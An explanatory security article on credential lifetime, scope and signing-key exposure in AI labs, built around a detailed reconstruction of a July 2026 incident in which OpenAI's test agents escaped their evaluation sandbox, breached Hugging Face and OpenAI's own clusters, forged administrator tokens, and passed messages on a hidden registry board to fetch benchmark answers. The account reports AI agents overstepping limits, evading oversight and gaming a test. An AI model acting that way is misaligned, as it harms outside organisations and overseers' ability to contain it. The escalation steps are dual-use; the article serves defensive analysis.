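# Credential scope and signing-key exposure in AI labs: protecting model weights and training clusters

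## Credentials, signing keys and clusters: the background

A credential is any secret that a person or program uses to access a computer system, such as a password, an API key, a token or a private key. In an AI lab, programs log in to other programs all day without human involvement. For example, a training job logs in to the storage that holds its data, and a build server logs in to the registry that distributes its packages. The lab's security depends heavily on how long each credential remains valid, how much it gives access to, and who can access the signing keys the lab uses to issue new ones.

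Those properties decide how far an intruder gets after breaking into one machine. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Software flaws let the models in, but SANS Internet Storm Center concluded from the two companies' first disclosures that "exposed service credentials did the heavy lifting" once the models could run code (*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*).

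### The parts of a lab's development environment

Most of the work happens on clusters, groups of machines that one piece of software manages as a single system. Frontier labs publish little about their clusters, while smaller developers publish more. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes a training cluster with 512 Nvidia H200 processors in 64 machines and a shared file system for checkpoints of several terabytes. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) saved during training.

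*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes three clusters at the information company Thomson Reuters. The primary cluster prepares data, runs the evaluation programs and hosts the long-lived services that everything else depends on. A GPU cluster at an outside provider does only training and other work that needs GPUs. The third cluster holds evaluation sandboxes, closed environments where a model under test runs code it has written. These sandboxes have no route to the internet or to the company's internal systems.

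OpenAI's sandboxes were less tightly sealed, for a practical reason. Some tasks required the model to install software, so OpenAI let the containers (isolated packages of a program and its files) fetch it from an internal server, JFrog Artifactory, in place of the public internet. A server of this kind is an artifact registry. It sat within reach of untrusted code and also served other parts of the research environment. The main parts of a typical lab, and the logins between them, look roughly like this:

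| Part | What it does | Programs that must log in to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Runs the jobs that train models | The scheduler and build system, to start jobs |
| Evaluation sandboxes | Run code that a model has written | The evaluation program, to start tests and collect results |
| Artifact registry | Stores and passes on packages and container images | The build system, to write; every machine that starts a container, to read |
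| Build system | Turns source code into packages and installs them | The source-code repository, to trigger a build |
| Secrets store | Hands passwords and keys to programs | Nearly every other part |
| Checkpoint storage | Holds saved copies of the weights | Training jobs, to write; evaluation and recovery programs, to read |

Even the last row involves several programs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training system in which a job writes a checkpoint about every 250 training steps. A scheduled upload job copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, and after a failure a recovery program relaunches training from the most recent valid one. The system deletes most old checkpoints but usually keeps one every 5,000 steps. As a result, there are many copies of the weights, stored in two places, and each program that handles them needs some form of access.

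### Kubernetes terms

Many labs manage their clusters with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers on machines and keeps them running. In 2024, OpenAI described a research infrastructure built on Kubernetes, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

A node is one machine in the cluster. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes places and runs together on a node. Namespaces divide the cluster into named compartments. Commands to the cluster go through a central program, the API server.

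A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, an administrator gives the account permissions by writing a role, which lists permitted actions (such as reading the jobs in one namespace), and then binding the role to the account. An account with no role can do almost nothing. The built-in `cluster-admin` role permits every action.

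A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it directly permits. Its reach is everything its holder can eventually read or change. Secret objects, for example, are records inside the cluster that hold credentials such as database passwords. A credential may permit only reading some of these records, but its holder can then use the passwords in them, so its reach includes whatever those passwords open.

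By default, every pod receives a file containing a token, the credential for its service account. Programs in the pod can read the file without special setup, and so can an intruder who runs code in the same container. An intruder who controls a node gains more, because the tokens of all the pods on that node pass through it. Administrators can disable this default for pods that never call the API server.

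### One login, step by step

Suppose an upload job like the one in *K2-Horizon* runs in a pod under a service account named `checkpoint-uploader`, and the storage service accepts the cluster's tokens. (On commercial clouds, the program usually has to exchange the cluster's token for one of the cloud's own first.) A single upload then goes as follows.

1. The Kubernetes agent on the node requests a token for this pod from the API server, and writes it to a file in the pod.
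2. The upload program reads the file and sends its request to the storage service. The request includes a line with the words `Authorization: Bearer`, followed by the token.
3. The storage service checks that the token is genuine and current, reads the identity from it, and looks up what that identity may do.
4. If the action is within the permitted scope, the service stores the checkpoint. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an expired token should bring back error 401, and a valid token with too little scope error 403.

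In this exchange, the cluster is the issuer, the service that signs tokens. The storage service is a verifier, which checks a token's signature before giving its holder access.

The upload program never proves that the token belongs to it. This makes the token a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that anyone who holds it can use in every way that any other holder can. The standard requires an encrypted connection so that nobody can read the token as it crosses the network, but that does not protect against someone who copies the file at one end.

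### What a token contains

The token in this example is a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, standardised. It consists of a header, a set of claims and a signature, with periods between them. Decoded and simplified, the upload job's token might look like this:

```
header      {"alg": "RS256", "typ": "JWT"}

claims      {"iss": "research-cluster",
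             "sub": "system:serviceaccount:training:checkpoint-uploader",
             "aud": "checkpoint-store",
             "iat": 1729601640,
             "exp": 1729605240}

signature   a long string computed from the header and the claims
```

The header gives the signing method. Among the claims, `iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the subject (the identity the holder will have), and `aud` is the audience (the service the issuer made the token for). The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 3,600 seconds apart, so this token works for an hour. Anyone who holds a signed token can read all of this, because the encoding doesn't hide it.

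The signature stops a holder from changing the expiry time or the name. The issuer computes it with a private key, called the signing key. Verifiers check it with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but cannot produce them. The standard also permits a simpler method in which one shared secret both creates and checks signatures. Every verifier must then hold that secret, so an intruder who breaks into any of them can make tokens.

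Kubernetes' API server checks five things about a service account's token: its signature, whether it has expired, whether the objects it refers to (such as the pod) still exist, whether it is valid yet, and whether its audience is correct. Other verifiers may check less. The JWT specification by Jones and colleagues makes the issuer, audience and expiry claims optional, so a token that never expires can still conform to it, and developers have to decide which claims each application will require.

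The check on the pod matters most after a token is stolen. Revoking a credential means making it stop working, which is complete only when every verifier rejects it. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* notes that there is no specific mechanism for revoking one of these tokens, but deleting the pod makes the API server reject it. A storage service that verifies tokens itself, using only the public key, cannot detect the deletion and will accept the stolen token until it expires.

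### Three faults

The first fault is a credential that stays valid too long. Before version 1.22, Kubernetes gave each pod a token with no expiry date, so a copy left in an old backup could keep working as long as the service account existed. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) proposed tokens with a fixed audience and lifetime. These are now the default and last an hour unless someone chooses otherwise, but an administrator can still create a permanent token by hand. Other software sets token lifetimes separately. In July 2026, the registry at OpenAI issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

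A credential can also grant more access than its holder needs. OpenAI gave many of its research containers the same registry credential so that they could fetch packages. The credential also let them write to the registry, and the models used it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. Sharing a credential also makes activity harder to trace, because a log entry does not identify which container used it. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account keeps even when it does not need them.

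The third fault is that someone can copy the issuer's signing key. If the private key sits in a file on the server that signs the tokens, an intruder who can run code on that server can read it. OpenAI's models took the key from the company's registry this way, then forged an administrator's token, which the registry accepted. The usual remedy is a key management service, which signs on request and never releases the key.

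### A stolen token and a stolen signing key

Someone who steals the upload job's token can act as `checkpoint-uploader` at the checkpoint store for the rest of the hour. The thief cannot change the account, the store or the expiry time without invalidating the token's signature. But a short lifetime does not guarantee a small loss, because the thief may use the time to find other credentials, and a thief who stays inside the pod can read each new token. The defenders do know which account to examine, and the issuer can also have a record of the token, since Kubernetes puts a unique ID in each one.

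Someone who steals the signing key can forge tokens with any claims they choose. A forged token can name an administrator as the subject and any service that trusts the key as the audience, with an expiry date ten years away. Because the same key signs forged and genuine tokens, a verifier cannot distinguish them by checking the signature. If the verifier also checks live records to confirm that the account and pod exist, the forger has to name real ones, but there are usually many to choose from.

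The usual defences against token theft do little against a stolen signing key. Short token lifetimes and cancelling forged tokens both fail because the thief can make a new token at any moment. The thief's access ends when verifiers stop accepting the key, but they then also reject every genuine token it signed, so all legitimate programs need new ones. This is a large part of why replacing a signing key in a hurry is disruptive.

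A thief who has the signing key can forge tokens on any computer without involving the issuer, so the issuer has no log of the forgery. The verifiers may still record the requests that follow, but under whichever name the thief chose. Jones and colleagues write in their standard that a token's contents can support a decision about trust only if the signing key is verifiably under the issuer's control.

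The damage from a stolen key depends on how many verifiers trust it. A key that serves one registry exposes that registry and whatever its contents can reach, while a key trusted by ten clusters exposes all ten.

### What an intruder stands to gain

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* quotes the company's description of them as sequences of numbers in a file, and a thief can copy that file. Chen and colleagues put the total cost of developing Thomson at about 40 million dollars, even though they started from models that others had released. Most of that went on research, engineering and experiments. Someone who copies the weights gets much of the benefit of that spending, and changing passwords afterwards does not recover the copy.

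An intruder with write access threatens the integrity of training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists the training framework, communication library, GPU driver and container image among the software a checkpoint depends on, and much of this software can pass through the artifact registry. A more direct attack is to alter a checkpoint in storage. *K2-Horizon* treats automatic restarts as routine, which is sensible at that scale. In any system that restarts automatically, an altered checkpoint could enter a training run without anyone deciding to load it, unless the recovery program verifies who wrote the file.

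Anyone with cluster-admin access controls the cluster's computing power and can stop the lab's jobs or start others. OpenAI's models reached this level of access in one of the company's own clusters in July 2026. Even a fairly small share of a big lab's machines would be useful to an intruder. Chen and colleagues, for example, never had more than 368 GPUs, and they estimate that the final training run of their larger model cost under 450,000 dollars. An intruder who also has access to the weights could run the model on the lab's own processors without having to move the weights past the monitors at the edge of the network.

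## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: from one worker to several clusters

The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must write a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The models ran as agents, which could run commands and act on the results without a person directing them. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and set out to take them. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

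Hugging Face's engineers published their reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. They had an unusually good record to work from because the agents' logs were still on the application from which they had launched the attack, a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. The company matched about 17,600 recovered actions with its own platform's logs, according to its account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to Saturday 11 July, when the agents went from one worker to several clusters.

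They used these credentials, in roughly this order:

| Date and time (UTC) | Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 14 user tokens | Uploads to Hugging Face under other people's names |
| 11 July | Secrets in a worker's environment | An internal database and cloud storage |
| 11 July | The node's cloud role | The cluster's API server, as that node |
| 11 July, by 19:53 | Service-account tokens valid for 24 hours | New pods anywhere in the cluster |
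| 11 July, 20:23 to 21:32 | A Secret object with 136 keys | The company VPN and the cluster connector, among others |
| 11 July, 21:23 | VPN key | The internal network for automated builds |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Connector credential | Cluster-admin on several clusters |
| From 11 July | JWT signing key | Private datasets |
| 12 and 13 July | Source-code integration | Write access to some private repositories |

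### Getting onto a worker

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on the message board that the agents kept in OpenAI's package registry, so agents in other test runs could use them. These bearer tokens still worked and allowed writing, which a program that only downloads models does not need.

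The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, according to OpenAI's count in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports a researcher's evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The researchers who reviewed that evidence found no sign that the attempt had led to a breach.

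Write access mattered because Hugging Face's own programs open the datasets that users upload. These programs run in pods called workers, in a production Kubernetes cluster. A software flaw let an uploaded dataset's settings name files on the worker itself, and the worker then returned their contents. Hugging Face's filter had already blocked the agents' attempts to make a worker fetch internal web addresses, but it checked only web addresses, not local files (Delinea, *Every credential was a read*, 2026).

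One of the files held the worker's environment, the named values that a program receives when it starts. These included keys for Amazon's cloud and a fixed database password. The agents got all of this on 11 July without running any code on the worker. Operators often put passwords in the environment because every program can easily read them there, but the environment does not log who reads them or make them expire. An agent also shared a production credential from the worker on the message board, and a separate test run reused it.

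At 19:59 that evening, the agents used the password to log in to an internal database belonging to the dataset service. Limiting what the password permitted was more useful protection than changing it daily or accepting logins only from the service's own workers. The agents used the password on the day they found it, so it might still have worked even if it changed daily. Restricting logins to the service's workers would not have stopped them because they already controlled some of those workers.

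### From the worker to the node

A second flaw let a dataset's settings run code on the worker. By 10:10 on 11 July the agents were reading the service-account token that Kubernetes had placed in the pod. They then targeted the identity of the machine running the pod.

Amazon's cloud can give a machine a role. Programs on the machine fetch temporary credentials for that role from the instance metadata service, which has a fixed local address. Most pods don't need the machine's role, but Hugging Face had not blocked them from reaching that address. Hatagale points out in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that this access is the default and rarely a deliberate choice. The agents fetched the role's credentials and used them to log in to the cluster's API server as the node.

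The node's identity could read fairly little, but a node has to request tokens for the service accounts of the pods it runs. One of these pods belonged to the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. The agents requested tokens for the driver's service account, and the API server issued them with a 24-hour lifetime, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes. The Kubernetes default is one hour.

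The storage driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face also had no admission policy (a rule that the API server applies to each new object before accepting it) against pods with full access to their node. At 19:53 the agents created such a pod and became root on the node, which gave them full control of the machine. They spread to eleven nodes and set their programs to restart, so deleting the pods would not have removed the programs. OpenAI instead reports code running on 41 workers and root access on "at least one" production node.

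The token's 24-hour lifetime probably did less harm than the role, because agents controlling the node could have requested a new token every hour. If the storage driver had lacked permission to create pods, or an admission policy had blocked this pod, they would have needed another way to get root.

### One Secret object with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's Secret objects, one of which held 136 keys. In a passage that Delinea quotes, Hugging Face wrote of this read that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it".

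Kubernetes grants access to a Secret object as a whole. A program that is allowed to read the object because it needs one key can also read the other 135, so the object needs as much protection as its most powerful key. Nobody has to approve the total number of keys in an object, and Everywan describes how a team that starts with three can have 136 a few years later.

Encrypting the cluster's storage would not have helped. This encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but the API server decrypts Secret objects for any caller with permission to read them. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service already encrypts Secret objects by default in current versions, according to trackr.live.

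One of the 136 keys let new machines join Hugging Face's VPN, the private network that connects the company's systems. The agents used it at 21:23, while they were still reading Secret objects. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN software, describes the key as reusable and long-lived. The agents copied it to sandboxes outside the company and enrolled 181 machines over several days. The key's tag gave each one the network access of a machine used for automated testing and builds. The agents then used the VPN to get around the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories. A single-use key would have admitted only one machine, and in Tailscale's view the long-lived key did not need to exist.

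### The connector credential

Another of the 136 keys did more damage than the rest. It belonged to an internal connector, a tool for managing access to Kubernetes clusters. Staff and programs log in to the connector instead of to each cluster separately, and it passes their requests to the right cluster. The clusters therefore have to trust the connector, which proves its identity to them with its own credential.

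Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential for all the clusters behind it, so anyone who copied the credential from one cluster could use it on the others. Separate clusters normally limit an intruder because a service account in one has no permissions in another. The shared credential removed that limit, even though no one had connected the clusters' networks or merged their user accounts.

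The company had also bound the connector's identity to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members have unrestricted access. The API server does not check the cluster's roles for them, so an administrator cannot reduce their access by editing a role. Kubernetes needs a group like this for emergencies, when a mistake in the roles has locked everyone else out, but a connector that handles everyday requests doesn't need to belong to it.

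The clusters shared a credential that had full rights on all of them. In Hugging Face's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". Sharing the credential or giving it full rights would have done much less damage alone. With a separate full-rights credential for each cluster, the agents would have gained only one cluster per stolen credential, and a shared credential with narrow rights would have let them see only a little of each cluster.

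At 22:43 the agents sent a request to the connector, which returned its complete list of clusters with the address and certificate of each. Within one second the agents had cluster-admin access to two of them. Delinea, following Hugging Face's account, adds that the connector's credential gave the same access on every cluster with this binding and that the agents reached most of them. This step involved no software flaw. As with OpenAI's shared registry credential, it was impossible to tell from log entries who was using the connector's credential.

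About twelve and a half hours had passed since the agents read the first service-account token at 10:10. OpenAI likewise reports that the agents went from running code in a single worker pod to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

#### Where the two companies' accounts differ

OpenAI describes the connector step more mildly, saying that an agent used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to the cluster. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod in a separate sandbox cluster, with full access to the pod's node. Soon afterwards, they created another pod in a second connected cluster.

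Much of the difference between the two companies' accounts seems to arise because Hugging Face describes the rights that came with the credential, while OpenAI describes what the agents did with them. Membership of `system:masters` always grants full rights, even if an administrator uses them only to list a cluster's contents. The new pods confirm that the agents could also make changes.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the number of clusters. Hugging Face says the agents reached most of the clusters with the binding, while OpenAI describes activity in three. The figure of 54 counts the destinations that the connector advertised, not the clusters that the agents entered, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The accounts also differ on timing. OpenAI says an agent used a worker's service-account token to read the connector's secret shortly before midnight, but Hugging Face's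 account puts the credential in use at least an hour earlier. Several agents were working at once, so the companies may have followed different ones.

Hugging Face's version is the safer guide for deciding what to rebuild. An intruder with cluster-admin access can create accounts or leave programs running in any cluster, so a cluster where the credential worked needs checking even if the only logged action is a list request.

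### The signing key and the code repositories

Besides the signing key for OpenAI's registry, the agents took a key that Hugging Face used to sign JWTs and kept in a Secret object. They then issued themselves short-lived identity tokens with valid signatures.

Hugging Face established only that these tokens worked on the services the agents tried, as trackr.live notes. Other services that trusted the key might have refused the tokens.

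The two companies also disagree on what the agents did with these tokens. According to Delinea, in July Hugging Face had seen the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using one on 12 July to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file came from CyberGym, another security benchmark. This is a good reason not to treat an early count of forged tokens as final, since the issuer has no log of them.

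The agents also had access to an integration with GitHub, which hosted the company's source code. The integration could change files and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the main code) in a small group of internal repositories.

On 13 July the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered the automatic build. The build ran their command, which contacted an outside address. Someone who can change the code that a build runs may be able to obtain the build system's credentials. This was the agents' aim, according to Hatagale's account, but they did not succeed. They also downloaded four private repositories during the intrusion.

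### What held

Some narrow permissions worked as intended. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained the cloud role of a different node and used it to log in to the API server. It could read that node and its pod, but the API server denied its requests for wider lists and for Secret objects. Other agents had reached root from the same kind of identity by using it to get tokens for a more powerful service account, which was not subject to the limits on the node's own permissions.

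Hatagale reports that the access policy on Hugging Face's cloud account denied every real change the agents attempted. The agents sent their destructive commands as trial runs, which check for permission without making a change. The policy limited the harm, as did the fact that the agents weren't trying to cause damage, but a defender can count only on the policy.

According to Delinea, the agents breached only one database, the one they entered at 19:59. They read from it, but Hugging Face's staff found no writes from the compromised nodes in the audit log for the whole period, and network records showed no bulk copying. The agents could not reach the company's other production databases.

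OpenAI and noze's summary of Hugging Face's review agree that no change to the source code shipped. OpenAI writes that the draft pull request was closed and its branch deleted before any merge or release. noze's summary reports no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a modified repository, though it may refer to what remained after the deletion. Hugging Face also found that its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints.

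The agents obtained the solutions they were seeking to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges, which were in five datasets. Those datasets were the only customer content that Hugging Face found they had accessed.

### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion while it was under way. An AI-assisted pipeline combined signals from several systems into a coherent picture of an attack, but it did not raise the alert to a level that would page the on-call engineers. It was a weekend, and the agents kept working until Monday, when the security team cut their network access.

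The delay made the intrusion harder to contain. The intrusion took almost ten hours to get from the first service-account token to root on a node, then less than three hours to get from root to cluster-admin on several clusters. An engineer who responded on Saturday afternoon could have dealt with a few workers and their secrets, but by Saturday night would have faced 136 stolen keys and a connector that every cluster trusted.

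The agents presented valid tokens and keys to services designed to accept them, so an alarm for failed logins would have missed most of the important steps. The source of the requests was a better warning sign. For instance, a dataset worker's node requested tokens for the storage driver, and machines outside the company joined its VPN as build machines.

### Repairs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists the first repairs. Engineers closed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened the admission rules for new pods. They also changed alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

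Pods can no longer reach the metadata service. Delinea considers this the most valuable fix because it would have stopped the agents from using code running in a pod to obtain a node's identity, and it requires only a configuration change. For the connector, Hatagale recommends a separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions it needs there. A stolen credential would then give access to only one cluster, and defenders could replace it without interrupting the others.

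Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, including the signing key, and began a wider rotation of its other secrets as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens as well. The wider rotation was sensible because the stolen credentials were hard to identify. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they copied, and a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest by working out the agents' encoding with the help of an AI model run on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials off another company's servers.

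On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own models were responsible for the intrusion.

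## OpenAI's own infrastructure in July 2026: a stolen signing key used again

In the same weeks as the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own research environment. OpenAI says these attacks did not help the agents get into Hugging Face, although the attacks and the intrusion both used flaws in the same package registry.

Almost everything known about the internal attacks comes from OpenAI itself, which had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

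### The shared registry credential

Each training or evaluation job ran in its own container, but many shared one registry credential, which OpenAI calls a "reader" credential in its timeline even though it also allowed writing. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the registry asking for a missing file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the registry to reach the internet through it.

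Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the shared credential undermined the separation between the containers. The registry treated all jobs using the credential as one user, so if an agent found a way to use it to get more access, every other job holding it could do the same.

On 26 June, an agent found that an old token-renewal service in the registry accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a validly signed one with administrator rights. The agents had not yet stolen the signing key. The registry signed the token itself, so a key management service would not have prevented this.

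Within 22 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts, which would keep working after the token expired. They also installed plugins that let them run commands inside the registry.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the research network. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the registry as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this as one of several missed warnings. Another was that an internal team had seen the message board in May.

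### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

The agents' traffic overloaded the registry late on 4 July and made it unavailable. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and the plugins. They took the registry offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt registry was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flawed token-renewal service, which closed the route from that credential to administrator rights. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered.

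By 8 July the agents had a new way to write messages. They put them in directory names, using requests that carried no credential, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR adds that an agent needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this. Removing the shared credential had not stopped the agents from writing to the registry, because it also let anonymous callers write.

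On 9 July the registry issued the anonymous tokens, which lasted a year and so would remain valid for many months after the evaluation that obtained them. Their scope was small, however, and OpenAI records that the agents' later attempts to get administrator rights failed. The long lifetime was a fault, but it seems to have contributed little to what followed.

In another attack that began that day, agents got the registry to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. They had prepared the image in an outside account, using a credential that its owner had leaked in a public archive of pasted text. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

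### The theft of the signing key on 13 July

On 13 July agents used another previously unknown flaw to run code inside the registry. They read its token-signing key, copied it to an outside site and forged an administrator's token. Half an hour later they used the token to list the registry's users, groups, permissions and licences.

On 26 June the agents had needed the registry to sign a token, and OpenAI could stop that by blocking one service. With the key, they could sign tokens anywhere, and repairing the flaw they had used to steal it would not have taken it away.

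OpenAI did not notice the theft at the time. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion announced the day before had affected OpenAI's data. The registry still trusted the stolen key two days later. Replacing the key before then would have made the stolen copy useless, unless the agents had stolen the new key too.

### A different model uses the key on 19 July

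On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found the encrypted signing key in a part of the registry's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's then-unreleased Astra model. They decrypted the key and signed a new administrator token, which the registry accepted.

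With a copied signing key, they could return through the normal login for as long as the registry trusted the key, so they did not need an implant, a hidden program that lets an intruder back into a system. Defenders can find an implant by searching the machine, and rebuilding the machine usually destroys it, but a copied key can be stored elsewhere. Responders had found the intrusion on 5 July by its accounts and plugins, but a search for similar traces could have missed a stolen key.

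The new agents needed only permission to read a cache to get the key, which the first group had stolen using a previously unknown software flaw.

The dates suggest that Horatau is wrong to blame the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving this material readable by anyone. OpenAI finished that cleanup on 6 July, a week before the recorded theft of the key, and did not do another before 19 July because nobody knew of the theft. The main failures were that the registry kept its key where code running on it could read it, and that no alarm sounded when code did read it.

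### How far the agents got

Agents in another evaluation that day used a recently published Linux flaw to escape a registry container and gain root access to its host. OpenAI does not attribute every later step to a specific evaluation, but together the agents gained deep access to the cloud environment that ran the company's test containers.

OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Willison, that the agents spread by obtaining cloud credentials from the instance metadata service, as the agents at Hugging Face had, and then exploiting service accounts with too many permissions. They also stole build-system tokens from a compromised worker's disk.

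By 14:43 UTC the agents had used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store. This was the same fault as Hugging Face's 136-key Secret object, on a larger scale. The secrets included the registry's master and join keys and the sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with sensor credentials may be able to interfere with intrusion detection, though OpenAI does not report that the agents tried this.

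The agents also gained cluster-admin privileges on a managed Kubernetes service and created a pod with access to its node's files. They used the credentials they had gathered to create public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to machines inside the network. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. The load balancers could have let other people into the network, whereas the agents had mostly been looking for ways out of it until then.

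At 12:03, two hours and 40 minutes before the entry for the 956 secrets, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from the registry's cloud roles. This alert led to OpenAI's discovery. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. If they had suspended those roles soon after noon, they might have prevented some of the later steps, although the agents had other credentials by then.

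### The response

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 registry repositories used for messages. They reinstalled the nodes they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Anyone with the signing key could act as an administrator without an account, so deleting the 22 accounts alone would not have been enough.

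OpenAI then blocked research containers from reaching the registry, and later removed the registry from that environment. This also made forged tokens useless there, because programs could no longer reach any service that accepted them. OpenAI's technical report does not mention replacing the signing key or state how many of the 956 secrets the company replaced. According to Willison's timeline, staff began revoking affected credentials on 19 July.

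The main changes fall into three groups:

| Concern | Changes made in July | Changes described in August |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Removed the shared registry credential and the agents' accounts | Tighter control of access to model weights; monitoring of identity and access activity across research environments |
| Networks and isolation | Cut outbound traffic; blocked new public load balancers; required a small virtual machine around each research job | Approved destinations only; two independent layers of network control; isolation or replacement of shared services |
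| Detection and response | Stopped ExploitGym and shut down the models involved | Monitoring of models' written reasoning; faster ways to halt an evaluation; tripwires; continuous attack tests by AI models |

Most of the plan concerns networks, isolation and monitoring. One section is headed "Research-wide network and access protections", but its four measures all deal with network traffic. The plan sets no maximum lifetime for tokens and does not say where the company will keep its signing keys. OpenAI may have made such changes without publishing them. Better isolation would make it harder for untrusted code to reach a service that holds a signing key, but an intruder who got through could still copy a key stored as it was on 13 July.

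The new response rules more directly address the decision of 27 June, when responders let the activity continue although they knew it was real. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate comes from tests the company ran after the event, when it knew what to look for.

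### New attacker or ordinary failure

OpenAI presents the case mainly as evidence of a new kind of attacker. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and in August the company called it a "warning shot". In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can share what they find and combine small weaknesses that a reviewer judged separately.

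Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in such operations. Platformer complains in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies.

METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board in under a week, and that by cooperating they reached some milestones they could not have reached alone. METR cautions that it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

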